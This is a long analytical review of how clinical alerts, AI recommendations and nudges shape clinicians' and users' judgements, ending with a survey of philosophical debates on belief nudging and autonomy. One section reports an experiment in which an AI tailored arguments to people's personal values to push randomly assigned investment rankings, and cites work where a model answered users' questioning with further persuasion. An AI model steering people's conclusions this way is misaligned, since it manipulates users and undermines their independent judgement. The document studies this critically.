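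Having users answer first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. A user who has committed to an answer may resist advice that contradicts it, even if the advice is correct.

Answering first does reliably provide a record of what the user thought without help. A hospital can then count how often advice turns right judgements into wrong ones and how often it corrects wrong ones. Calibration that accounts for the nurse's own level of worry also requires this record.

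### Evidence for and against, and questions

A system can also present arguments for more than one answer. Fregosi and colleagues are testing two "judicial" designs on medical students and clinicians. In one, a single system presents two diagnoses with an argument for each. In the other, two systems each present an argument for a different diagnosis. The user decides between them, as a judge would. Each participant also works through cases with an ordinary recommendation, so the researchers can compare accuracy and confidence.

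The researchers have published their study design but no results. They acknowledge that practice or fatigue could distort the comparison, because every participant sees the ordinary recommendations first. Their questionnaire may be useful however well the designs being tested work, because it asks about things that measures of accuracy and trust leave out: whether users felt steered, whether the decision felt like their own and whether they feel responsible for it.

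Presenting several options does not by itself make people more critical. The radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses were the most likely to repeat the model's mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses. Their list also favoured one diagnosis, since it ranked all five and labelled the first "best fit" in their published example. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a study of treatment advice for sepsis in which clinicians found comparisons with alternative treatments especially persuasive. Showing alternatives can therefore make a recommendation more convincing instead of prompting people to question it.

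Even-handedness can also mislead. If a patient's risk is 0.95, giving equally long cases for calling the doctor and for waiting would make the decision seem closer than it is. The nurse needs to know how strong the arguments are, but a system that conveys this is close to making a recommendation again. Benk and Miller's experiment gives some reason to accept the drawbacks of even-handedness, since people were no less accurate when weighing hypotheses than when receiving recommendations.

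Designers can instead make each claim easy to check. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that explains Chinese court judgments to people without legal training and links its explanations to the passages behind them. The tool is meant to preserve what the paper calls epistemic agency, which includes readers' ability to question the AI's claims and control their own conclusions. In a test with 16 people, readers worked faster with the tool than with an ordinary PDF and felt they understood the judgments better, but their comprehension scores did not reliably differ. Readers' sense of how much they have understood is a poor guide to their actual comprehension, though a sample of 16 could easily miss a real improvement.

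Some researchers would have AI ask questions instead of giving a verdict. Fregosi and colleagues describe "reflection machines", which raise counterarguments to a user's first idea, and a proposal by Sarkar for AI that acts as a provocateur instead of an assistant. Xu would like health chatbots to send patients to the doctor with observations, uncertainties and questions instead of a diagnosis they already believe. Zewe reports a related idea for clinicians, who would commit to a hypothesis before the AI points out other conditions to consider.

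A question can still suggest an answer. "Have you considered sepsis?" doesn't give a verdict, but neither did the warning that led the Brisbane nurses to fixate on sepsis; it only suggested the condition. "What else could explain these readings?" leaves more possibilities open but gives less help. None of these proposals includes a test of whether questions improve decisions, so the case for using questions rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

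### Personalised advice

In an investment experiment that combined several of these protections, the AI still influenced people. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug companies' shares as long-term investments. Everyone gave a ranking before talking to the AI, and also saw an argument for and against each company. The AI (GPT-5.4) had instructions to remind people periodically that the decision was theirs and never to ask them to change it.

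The researchers rotated the AI's ranking so that each of the six possible rankings came up equally often. They had chosen companies that people with different priorities could rank differently and defend their choice. For half the participants, the AI also tied its arguments to personal details such as their work, age, income and values, while keeping the evidence and the sequence of argument the same. Someone who valued security might hear that a company suited a person who would "rather own something that lasts".

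The share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% without this tailoring to 59.2% with it, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's manner of speaking to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings, so the increase seems to have come from the tailored content.

The AI used the same personal details to argue for whichever ranking the rota produced. If someone valued security, it would have cited security in favor of one company under one assignment and a different company under another. Tailoring could be a service if it instead helped people see which shares suited their values.

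People who received tailored arguments said the AI had influenced them more, but their ratings of its correctness, trustworthiness, intelligence and four other qualities did not detectably change. A company that measured satisfaction or trust without asking about influence would therefore have missed the effect. Knowing about the influence did not cancel it. Trying to check an answer can also expose people to more persuasion. Harvard D3 describes work in which professionals questioned a model's output and received further arguments for accepting it.

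### Managing the method or the answer

Someone might object that all these designs manage how people think. A hospital that makes a nurse commit to a judgement, weigh two cases or answer a question has decided how the nurse should reason. The usual reply is that such designs guide the reasoning but leave the conclusion open, much as requiring jurors to hear both sides favours neither side.

The reply holds for a design that would work the same way whichever answer the user preferred. Asking every nurse for a judgement before revealing 0.18 meets this condition. A question that appears only when the nurse disagrees with the model fails it, because nurses will soon learn to read the question as a correction. Arguments for and against calling the doctor can also fail it if one side cites the patient's own readings and the other offers generalities.

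Even a design that favours no answer has drawbacks. Requiring nurses to make a judgement first takes time, which matters most on a busy night, and an experienced nurse's quick impression may be better than the reasons the nurse can put into words. A hospital should have to show that the method improves decisions, but that is easier to test than whether every nurse ought to share the hospital's view of when to call.

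Rahman and colleagues' use of a rota suggests a way to test whether a design guides how users reason without steering what they conclude. Designers could take cases with more than one defensible answer, randomly assign which answer the system favours, and record what users conclude. If users' conclusions follow the assignment, the design is steering them to an answer, whatever its designers intended.

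## Alerts, defaults and required justifications in clinical software

Hospital software can change what a nurse does by making one response take more effort than another, even if the figure on the screen, its wording and the reasons behind it stay the same. Suppose the ward's software recommends calling the doctor at a risk of 0.18. The table lists five ways to deliver that recommendation, ordered by how much effort each usually requires from a nurse who would rather wait.

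| Device | What a nurse who disagrees must do | Effect on reading, conclusion and action |
|---|---|---|
| Passive note in the patient's record | Nothing | The nurse may never read it, so it may affect nothing |
| Pop-up | Close the window | The nurse probably reads it, and can still conclude and do anything |
| Preselected order, with the call already ticked | Notice the tick and remove it | The call can go out before the nurse has read the figure or concluded anything |
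| Required reason | Write why no call is needed | The nurse has to state a conclusion, and acting on it takes effort |
| Block | Give in, since the record stays locked until someone calls | The software settles the action, whatever the nurse reads or concludes |

The threshold formula shows what the effort does. Let c be the cost of overriding the recommendation, in the same units as the benefit B of needed treatment and the harm H of needless treatment. Waiting is now worth −c instead of zero, so calling is better for the nurse when pB − (1 − p)H > −c, which gives

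p > (H − c) / (H + B).

For the nurse with a threshold of 0.25, H = 1 and B = 3. At a risk of 0.18, calling has an expected value of −0.28, so this nurse waits if the burden of overriding, c, is zero and calls if c is greater than 0.28. The nurse's risk estimate and priorities are the same in both cases. If c exceeds H, the nurse would call even for a patient with no risk.

The formula treats the nurse's trouble and the patient's welfare as interchangeable, but a conscientious nurse will put up with a lot of typing for a patient. Still, small inconveniences add up over a shift, and they matter most when the nurse is busy or disagrees only mildly.

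### Why clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override most of the drug alerts they see and go ahead with the order. A systematic review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, cites override rates of 49 to 96%, and *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a median of 87% for drug interaction warnings.

The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who get too many irrelevant warnings stop reading them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and didn't follow the nurses over time, so differences between wards could explain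 some of the gap.

Irrelevant warnings are common. An independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, cited in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, found that only 12% of its alerts were correct, so a clinician who dismissed every alert unread would be right 88% of the time. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. An override may instead reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision, according to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*. Yet researchers have mostly inferred fatigue from overrides and response times, as *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* points out.

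The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts can be hard to interpret. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%), which together account for three in five overrides. These doctors may have read the warning and taken precautions while keeping the drug, or they may have chosen whatever closed the window, and the override rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

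Some overrides follow a pattern that inattention alone would not produce. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes make them slower to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of the warnings overall but only 40% when the patient had taken such painkillers before, which implies an acceptance rate of 96% for everyone else. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again, but renewing prescriptions out of habit would produce much the same pattern.

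### Gentle alerts and forceful ones

A passive note often fails because clinicians don't open it. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared a note with a pop-up in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days, and the researchers randomized 596 visits by patients whose risk was at least 2%. In half of the visits, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and a clinician who hovered over them saw a message about assessing the patient. In the other half, the message also popped up automatically. Clinicians chose to assess suicide risk in 42% of the visits with a pop-up and 4% of those without.

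The patients' notes show a smaller effect. Clinicians documented an assessment in 63 of the 121 pop-up visits where they had chosen to make one. Those 63 were 22% of all pop-up visits, compared with 4% of visits with the passive note and 8% in the same clinics a year earlier. Some clinicians probably made an assessment and didn't write it down, while others may have clicked that option just to close the window.

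It is also unclear how many alerts deserved attention. The average predicted risk of about 3.4% implies roughly 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients, but the researchers found none in either group. Unless the records missed nearly all the attempts, the predicted risk was much too high. Asking about suicide may still be worthwhile at a much lower risk, but clinicians who ignored the note had more reason to do so than the headline result suggests.

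Forceful alerts have the opposite problem. In 2006 and 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues tested one in a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. Penn Medicine calls the alert a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs, using a deliberately inconvenient method. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, the clinician had to call the pharmacy.

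With the block, clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 alerts under the hospitals' usual practice. But the ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited for a drug they needed, although none came to harm. The board had originally rejected the trial because the block seemed so sure to work that it would be unethical to leave some patients without it.

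The trial's main measure could not have revealed the delays, because it counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even when the patient needed it. Across 194 alerts, the block prevented roughly 85 more drug pairings than usual practice would have, or about 21 for each known delay. The block was therefore worth having only if the harm from a delay was less than about 21 times the average benefit of preventing a pairing. Some of those pairings would have been appropriate, since Penn Medicine notes that patients sometimes need both drugs.

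Designers can't fully solve this problem with better wording. Clinicians can ignore a gentle alert whether or not they have a good reason, and a block stops them either way. Staff at a Boston hospital, interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, suggested a compromise in which more dangerous problems trigger more interruptive alerts.

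### Traffic-light alerts in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has put that compromise into practice. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model (GPT-4o when researchers first studied it) to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell leads to advice that the clinician may ignore, and a red pop-up stays until the clinician has viewed and acknowledged it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains how Penda arrived at this design. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In tests of the new version, gaps in the patient's history set off so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the standard, but missing vital signs still trigger one. Penda also found that advice given when the patient left for the pharmacy came too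 late, because clinicians had often explained the plan already and felt awkward about changing it.

In Korom and colleagues' study of 39,849 visits, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomized trial with 103 clinicians, found better notes with the tool but no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

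Clinicians had to acknowledge the red alerts but could disagree with them. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 18 of those 232 refusals justified. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* suggests that the minority of unsuitable alerts reduced clinicians' trust in the tool, so they ignored good advice as well.

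A panel that reviews cases afterwards may not know everything the clinician knew, such as what the patient could afford. Patients also did about as well without the tool, so much of the ignored advice may have made little difference over two weeks. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that clinicians who override an alert are usually using good judgement.

### Steering attention and steering the answer

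Designers can resolve part of the conflict between gentle and forceful alerts by distinguishing what an alert steers from how forceful it is. An alert can steer a clinician's attention, by changing what they look at or check, or steer their answer, by favouring a particular conclusion or action once they have looked. The Vanderbilt pop-up was forceful, but it only pushed clinicians towards an assessment. A note that reads "start antibiotics" steers the answer even if it is easy to ignore.

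Designers have more reason to push hard when they are steering a clinician's attention than when they are steering a decision. A wrong alert takes a few minutes of the clinician's time, but a patient may suffer from a treatment that the software made hard to refuse. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a program that used machine learning to prompt conversations with seriously ill patients. The share of patients with a documented conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%, and the prompt did not determine what they decided.

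The same alert can settle one clinician's decision and only direct another's attention. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a system that automatically summons a hospital's emergency team. It works much like a default, because a nurse doesn't have to decide to make the call. The system settles whether to call, but the team it alerts must still choose the patient's treatment. Nahass and colleagues, who evaluated the system, found more team activations and fewer deaths after automatic calls, but this association does not establish that the calls saved lives.

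Sepsis alerts are harder to classify. "Breathing rate up, blood pressure down: examine this patient" directs the clinician's attention, while "Start antibiotics", with the order already ticked, pushes them toward a particular answer. "Possible sepsis" is somewhere between the two. It names one explanation without mentioning treatment, and that can narrow a clinician's search, as the Brisbane interviews suggested.

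An AI display might lead physicians to consider a treatment merely by mentioning it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud about sepsis cases with different AI displays. For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, though not always as a recommendation. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and 9 of those prescribed them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. With so few people, the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.07).

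Another display in the same experiment comes closer to steering only the physicians' attention. It flagged as unusual a patient's history of heart valve disease, a history that might be a reason to give less fluid. The flag prompted four of the five physicians who saw it to look for further evidence. They decided that the old problem had resolved and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the AI would have suggested.

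The largest trial of a sepsis alert, SCREEN, combined both kinds of steering. It covered 60,055 admissions at five Saudi hospitals and used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state rather than a learned model. At first the software recorded alerts without displaying them, and wards then switched to visible alerts in random order. NEJM Journal Watch reports that staff were expected to acknowledge and document each visible alert. The alert also led to a workflow that recommended tests, fluids and antibiotics where appropriate.

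Critical Care Reviews reports that 14.4% of patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours of a visible alert, compared with 6.8% after a silent one. The difference in testing for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, was smaller (14.2% and 10.3%). After adjustment, the risk of death in hospital was 15% lower with visible alerts, although the raw rates were almost identical (3.2% and 3.1%). The odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics, were 30% higher with visible alerts. The trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic and its mix of patients changed over time, so all these comparisons depend heavily on the adjustments.

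An alert could increase treatment without steering clinicians' conclusions, because clinicians who look sooner will also find more patients to treat. False alarms would be better evidence of steering. If an alert only directs attention, clinicians should examine patients who don't have sepsis and then leave most of them untreated. If it also steers conclusions, these patients should get more fluids and antibiotics than similar patients whose alerts were hidden. SCREEN's design makes this comparison possible, though someone would have to judge who had sepsis without knowing which alerts were visible.

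Some sepsis systems, such as TREWS, a machine learning alert used in five US hospitals, prompt clinicians to confirm for themselves that the patient has sepsis. Patients whose clinicians acted on the TREWS alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than patients whose alerts went unaddressed. This doesn't show that the alert itself saved lives, because clinicians chose which alerts to act on. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems in live use, including TREWS. It found consistent improvements in care processes but limited evidence of benefit to patients. It concludes that benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do with it as on how well the model ranks patients.

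### What a required reason does

A hospital that asks clinicians for a written reason appears to respect their judgement, because it accepts any reason. The best-known trial of the method, by Meeker and colleagues, involved 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Its protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, starts from the possibility that doctors who prescribe antibiotics for colds and flu already know the guidelines. The trial was therefore designed to change what well-informed doctors did, not to correct a misunderstanding.

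In one group of practices, the software prompted clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for such an illness to type a justification into the patient's record. Over 18 months, antibiotic prescribing for these illnesses fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in this group, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that the difference between the two declines was 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), and that a smaller pilot had found no significant effect. Meeker and colleagues also tried offering a ready-made list of non-antibiotic treatments, the closest they came to a default, but it had no statistically significant effect.

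The requirement seems to have worked largely as a deterrent. *A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature* describes it as adding effort and, because other people could see the justification, social pressure. If writing reasons had changed what clinicians believed about antibiotics, the effect should have outlasted the prompts. But CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that a year after the trial ended, the only group still doing better than the controls was the one that had received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers.

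Requiring clinicians to justify an antibiotic prescription can be reasonable. Antibiotics don't cure colds or flu, needless use breeds resistance that harms other people, and the trial left out patients whose other conditions might have warranted an antibiotic. But a nurse who waits when the risk is 0.18 has not broken a comparable guideline, so requiring a justification for waiting would penalise a reasonable difference in values.

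Whether a reason records a judgement also depends on how the hospital uses it. If the hospital reads the reasons and uses them to correct the alert, clinicians get something in return for their effort. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to summarize such comments for this purpose. If the hospital only counts overrides, clinicians will learn to enter whatever dismisses the alert fastest. Making comments optional spares clinicians the effort but loses most of the record. In the Vanderbilt trial, clinicians left 40 comments across 596 visits.

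A hospital can keep the record and remove the bias by requiring a reason for either choice. If the nurse has to write a line whether they call or wait, c cancels out of the comparison and the threshold returns to H / (H + B). This would take more of everyone's time, so it makes sense only for decisions important enough to document anyway.

### Nudging clinicians to question the AI

*AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) proposes using interface design to make clinicians think more critically about AI. In its example, a model estimates a patient's chance of surviving for a year after a procedure. A few questions or a checklist on the screen would ask the physician to record other clinical, psychological or social factors, or expert opinions, that support or challenge the estimate. The patient's version would show the same estimate alongside an exercise in choosing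 treatment goals. The answers could also help researchers study how the tool affects decisions.

They openly describe this as nudging, and accept that someone has to decide what counts as a good decision. They want many kinds of people, not just developers, to help decide this, and expect the answer to vary with the tool. For example, a model that predicts mental illness in teenagers raises questions about keeping a patient's future open that a lung cancer model for adults does not.

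The checklist steers attention if every physician has to fill it in and it gives equal room to evidence for and against the estimate. It would steer the answer if only physicians who followed the AI had to complete it. Agreeing would then take more work, and the threshold for acting on a recommendation to call would rise to (H + c) / (H + B), where c is the burden of the paperwork. Even the nurse with a threshold of 0.10, who has good reason to call at 0.18, would wait if c were more than 0.80 on the same scale.

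Kostick-Quenet and Gerke recognize that clinicians can rely on AI too little as well as too much, but their interface is meant to reduce overreliance. The Kenyan clinicians mostly relied on AI too little, at least in the expert panel's view, and another prompt to doubt the software might have led them to reject more good advice. The experiments that Kostick-Quenet and Gerke cite in support tested similar prompts in settings such as online discussion and privacy choices. A clinical trial of the checklist would have to count both the correct estimates that physicians rejected and the wrong ones they caught.

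## Nudges aimed at beliefs, and whether they bypass reasoning

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book *Nudge* made the idea popular, argue that anyone who arranges a choice will influence it. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a pension plan has to either enrol employees who fill in no form or leave them out. Since any arrangement will sway people, they favour one that benefits them. Wording a risk raises the same problem. For a patient with a risk of 0.18, the ward screen could read "18 in 100 such patients deteriorate" or "82 in 100 such patients stay stable". The two sentences are equivalent because every patient does one or the other, but the designer has to pick one or at least put one first.

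Equivalent wordings can lead to different choices. Goldin (2016), in *Which Way to Nudge*, cites a report that more patients chose a treatment when it was described as having a 90% survival rate than when it was described as having a 10% death rate. That doesn't establish that nurses would respond similarly to the ward's wording, and the evidence on nudging in general is disputed. The philosopher David Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, assumes that nudges work but cites a 2022 analysis by Maier, Bartos, Stanley and Wagenmakers, which found no evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias (the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones).

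Critics of Thaler and Sunstein reply that influence can be unavoidable without being intended. Food has to go somewhere, but nobody has to choose the spot in order to influence what customers eat. *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* (Grundmann, 2021) therefore considers only intentional nudges, although Thaler and Sunstein's definition also covers accidental ones.

Testing a display makes this distinction harder to apply. A designer who writes "82 in 100 stay stable" without considering its effect influences nurses unintentionally. Once a test shows that this wording leads to fewer calls, the designer may still keep it because it fits the screen, but now does so knowing its effect. That still isn't intentional nudging in Grundmann's sense, but the lack of intent is a poor excuse for keeping the wording.

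### From nudged choices to nudged beliefs

A pension default works partly because changing it takes effort, so it can affect employees who have no beliefs about pensions. The wording of a risk figure works mostly by changing what the nurse believes about the patient. Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025), in *Nudging for judging that p*, suggest that steering behaviour directly threatens autonomy much as coercion does, whereas steering beliefs is closer to deception, because people remain free to act but do so on information that someone else has arranged.

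Grundmann defines a belief nudge as an intentional act that makes a person more likely to hold a belief by triggering fast, unreflective mental processes. The nudge doesn't change the facts presented to the person. The person can still revise the belief on new evidence, which distinguishes nudging from brainwashing.

Piedrahita and Vermaire think this definition is based on the wrong features. If you take out a new phone in front of a friend, the friend will believe without reflection that you own it, but you have simply provided evidence. Nudges can also change the facts. When a campaign hires a beloved actor to read its advertisement, viewers learn that the actor was willing to appear.

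On their stricter account, a belief nudge changes a person's circumstances in a way that makes a belief more likely and preserves the person's rational control over it, but the effect does not come from the strength of the reasons the nudge gives. The actor's appearance is slight evidence that the advertisement is honest, and it works as a nudge if it sways viewers much more than that evidence justifies. So nobody can identify a belief nudge just by looking at a screen, because whether something is one depends on how strongly users react and how strongly they should.

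### Whether a nudged belief can be knowledge

Grundmann's main example is a charismatic politician, John, whom a court has convicted of murder on overwhelming evidence. Loyal party members refuse to believe he is guilty. Alicia, the court's public relations manager, selects unflattering photographs of John and frames the story of the trial to make him seem suspicious. Mia, a party member, starts to dislike John and therefore believes he is guilty. Her belief is true, and she has seen evidence for it, but the evidence is not what persuaded her.

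According to Grundmann, Mia can still know that John is guilty, provided that Alicia knows the truth, wants Mia to believe it, and steers people's beliefs systematically and effectively. The argument also depends on two assumptions about knowledge.

1. Knowledge is safe belief, meaning belief from a method that could not easily have produced a false one.
2. The method can include things outside the believer's head. "Believing what one's dislikes suggest" would often mislead Mia, but "being steered by Alicia" would not.

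To support the second assumption, Grundmann imagines a demon that stops a clock at 8:15 on odd days of the month. Someone who always checks the clock at 8:15 gets the right time every day, but seems to know the time only on even days. The person does the same thing each morning, so the difference must lie in the clock. Grundmann concedes that both assumptions are controversial and presents the conclusion as conditional on them.

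Matheson and Joly Chock (2021), in a reply also titled *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, object that a reliable nudger could then give knowledge to someone with no evidence. They also ask which method must be reliable, a question philosophers call the generality problem. Alicia might be good at steering beliefs in general but bad at steering them with photographs, and nothing in the account determines which record counts. Finally, Mia would lose her knowledge if the campaign failed with everyone else, because it would no longer be effective.

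They prefer evidentialism, the view that a justified belief must rest on evidence, and argue that a nudged belief can meet this standard. On some accounts, Mia's belief rests on the evidence as long as she thinks the evidence supports it. On others, the evidence must help cause the belief, but a nudge may be what finally leads her to form it.

In a reply to critics, Grundmann (2021) rejects the first route because a person can think that evidence supports a belief without holding the belief for that reason. He accepts that a nudge could remove a bias and so let someone respond to the evidence, but denies that this happened to Mia, because the photographs would have persuaded her even if she had never seen the evidence. On the stubborn party members, he points out that other people's errors can affect whether you know something. If a stopped clock misleads everyone else, you don't know the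 time just because you happened to look at the right moment. He offers no solution to the generality problem, but notes that other philosophers have proposed some.

The reply describes Mia's psychology convincingly, but that makes it harder to accept that she knows. Piedrahita and Vermaire give a more troubling example, in which a prosecutor exploits a juror's racism to convict a guilty defendant. Even if such prosecutors only do this when the defendant is guilty, the juror doesn't seem to know that the defendant is guilty. Anyone who agrees has to reject at least one of Grundmann's two assumptions.

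### Whether nudges give reasons

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Levy rejects the premise that nudges bypass reasoning. A default or a prominent position can work as an implied recommendation, and it is reasonable to follow a recommendation from someone trustworthy, even if we do so quickly and without noticing. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), Levy proposes that a mental process is part of reasoning when it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation.

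An experiment by Aberegg, Haponik and Terry shows the appeal of this view. When lung specialists read about a patient, 54% ordered a CT scan, but 71% let the scan go ahead when they read that it had already been ordered and not yet performed. The difference looks like a bias towards leaving things alone, but on Levy's account another doctor's order is also evidence that the patient needs a scan.

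Grundmann answers that many nudges are too powerful to be mere advice. Making organ donation the default raises donor numbers more than open appeals from politicians and doctors, although an implied recommendation should carry no more weight than an explicit one. Grundmann also expects that shoppers who knew a supermarket had arranged its shelves at random would still slightly favour products at eye level. In an experiment by Solomon Asch, people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line 37% of the time.

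Levy is probably right about part of the effect. Grundmann cites a meta-analysis suggesting that defaults work mainly because they imply a recommendation and because people prefer the status quo. Under Piedrahita and Vermaire's definition, a nudge can give someone a reason and still move them further than that reason warrants.

### Nudges that leave reasoning no worse

The philosopher Miyazono accepts that nudged beliefs are often irrational but argues that a nudge is justifiable if it makes the person more likely to form a true belief and no more likely to form an irrational one. A nudge can meet the second condition when the bias it uses is unavoidable. If every wording frames a risk somehow, a person who reads the helpful wording is no more influenced by framing than they would have been otherwise. Miyazono doesn't claim that every acceptable nudge must meet both conditions.

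Piedrahita and Vermaire use the term "enabling nudges" for nudges that help people reason. Suppose someone introduces a distraction that would stop you from drawing the right conclusion from good evidence, and someone else removes it in time. Removing the distraction is also a nudge, because it changes your circumstances without giving you a new reason. But you then believe the truth because of your evidence. Unlike Alicia's photographs, enabling nudges can produce knowledge under ordinary theories of what knowledge is.

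### The autonomy objection

Enoch's objection to nudging applies even when a nudge is open, harmless and successful. Enoch distinguishes two values within autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over what one does, and non-alienation is living in line with one's deep commitments. In Enoch's example, a cafeteria customer who keeps kosher is tempted by the bacon, so the owner moves it away from eye level to help. The customer can still take the bacon, so sovereignty is intact, and not taking it fits the customer's commitments.

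According to Enoch, the nudge damages the connection between the two. Ideally, the customer would stay true to the commitment because the choice was their own, but here a good explanation has to mention where the owner put the bacon. Enoch compares this to a skilled archer who hits the target by a fluke, so that the archer's skill doesn't explain the hit.

The damage to autonomy is greater when the nudge has a stronger effect, and smaller when the cafeteria announces what it is doing. If the bacon is in the same place by accident, its position influences the customer just as much but usually does little or no damage, because people explaining the choice would seldom think to mention it. Nudging therefore always falls short of the ideal but is not always wrong. Enoch suggests it is wrong when the people involved owe each other something better. A hospital that holds nurses responsible for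 their judgement arguably owes them something better than nudging, at least in decisions that call for judgement.

Enoch doesn't want the objection to cover plain information. Telling the customer that a dish contains bacon also explains why the customer avoids it, but Enoch sees no threat to autonomy there, partly because the customer reasons with the information instead of having their reasoning bypassed. Enoch acknowledges that bypassing reasoning is a condition added to the main account. That condition is crucial for a risk display, and applying it requires deciding which influences bypass reasoning, the question on which Levy and Grundmann disagree.

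Levy goes further, arguing that refusing to nudge can threaten autonomy by depriving people of good reasons. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), a reply to Geoff Keeling, Levy concedes only that nudges of this kind may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2023), Parmer identifies a danger that remains even if Levy is right about reasoning. People can reason well while being nudged, and a designer can rely on that to lead them towards the designer's own ends.

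The main alternative to nudging is what Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call boosting, or improving people's reasoning instead of working around it. Enoch thinks boosting, done well, may leave autonomy fully intact. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) describes teaching lay people and experts to use absolute risks and simple decision trees. Gigerenzer objects to justifying nudges by people's supposed irrationality, because this suggests that education is hopeless, but he doesn't oppose all nudges. Grundmann admits that a well-meaning nudger misses a chance to make people harder to manipulate, though nudging may still be attractive where education fails.

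### One risk in two wordings

Suppose the ward's screen has always read "82 in 100 stay stable". The hospital finds that only 60 of 100 nurses who see this realize that the patient's risk is well above the usual 3 to 5%. With "18 in 100 deteriorate", 80 of 100 do, so the hospital switches to that wording. (The nurse numbers are invented.) The nurses' belief is true, which matters because several of these views judge a nudge by whether it leads to true beliefs. They would offer much less guidance on a nudge towards the belief that 18% is "a lot".

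| View | Verdict on the switch | Premise it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Grundmann | The 20 extra nurses can know that the risk is above usual | Reliable steering is enough for knowledge |
| Matheson and Joly Chock | They can know it if their belief rests on evidence they have | Justified belief needs evidence |
| Levy | The wording may have given them a reason | Nurses take it as implied advice |
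| Miyazono | Justifiable | Some framing was unavoidable |
| Piedrahita and Vermaire | A nudge, if nurses react more than the wording warrants | What matters is the strength of the reason, not the speed of the response |
| Enoch | Some loss of autonomy, which may not be wrong | The hospital's intention helps explain what nurses do |
| Boosting | Better to teach nurses to convert each wording into the other | Nurses can use the skill on a busy shift |

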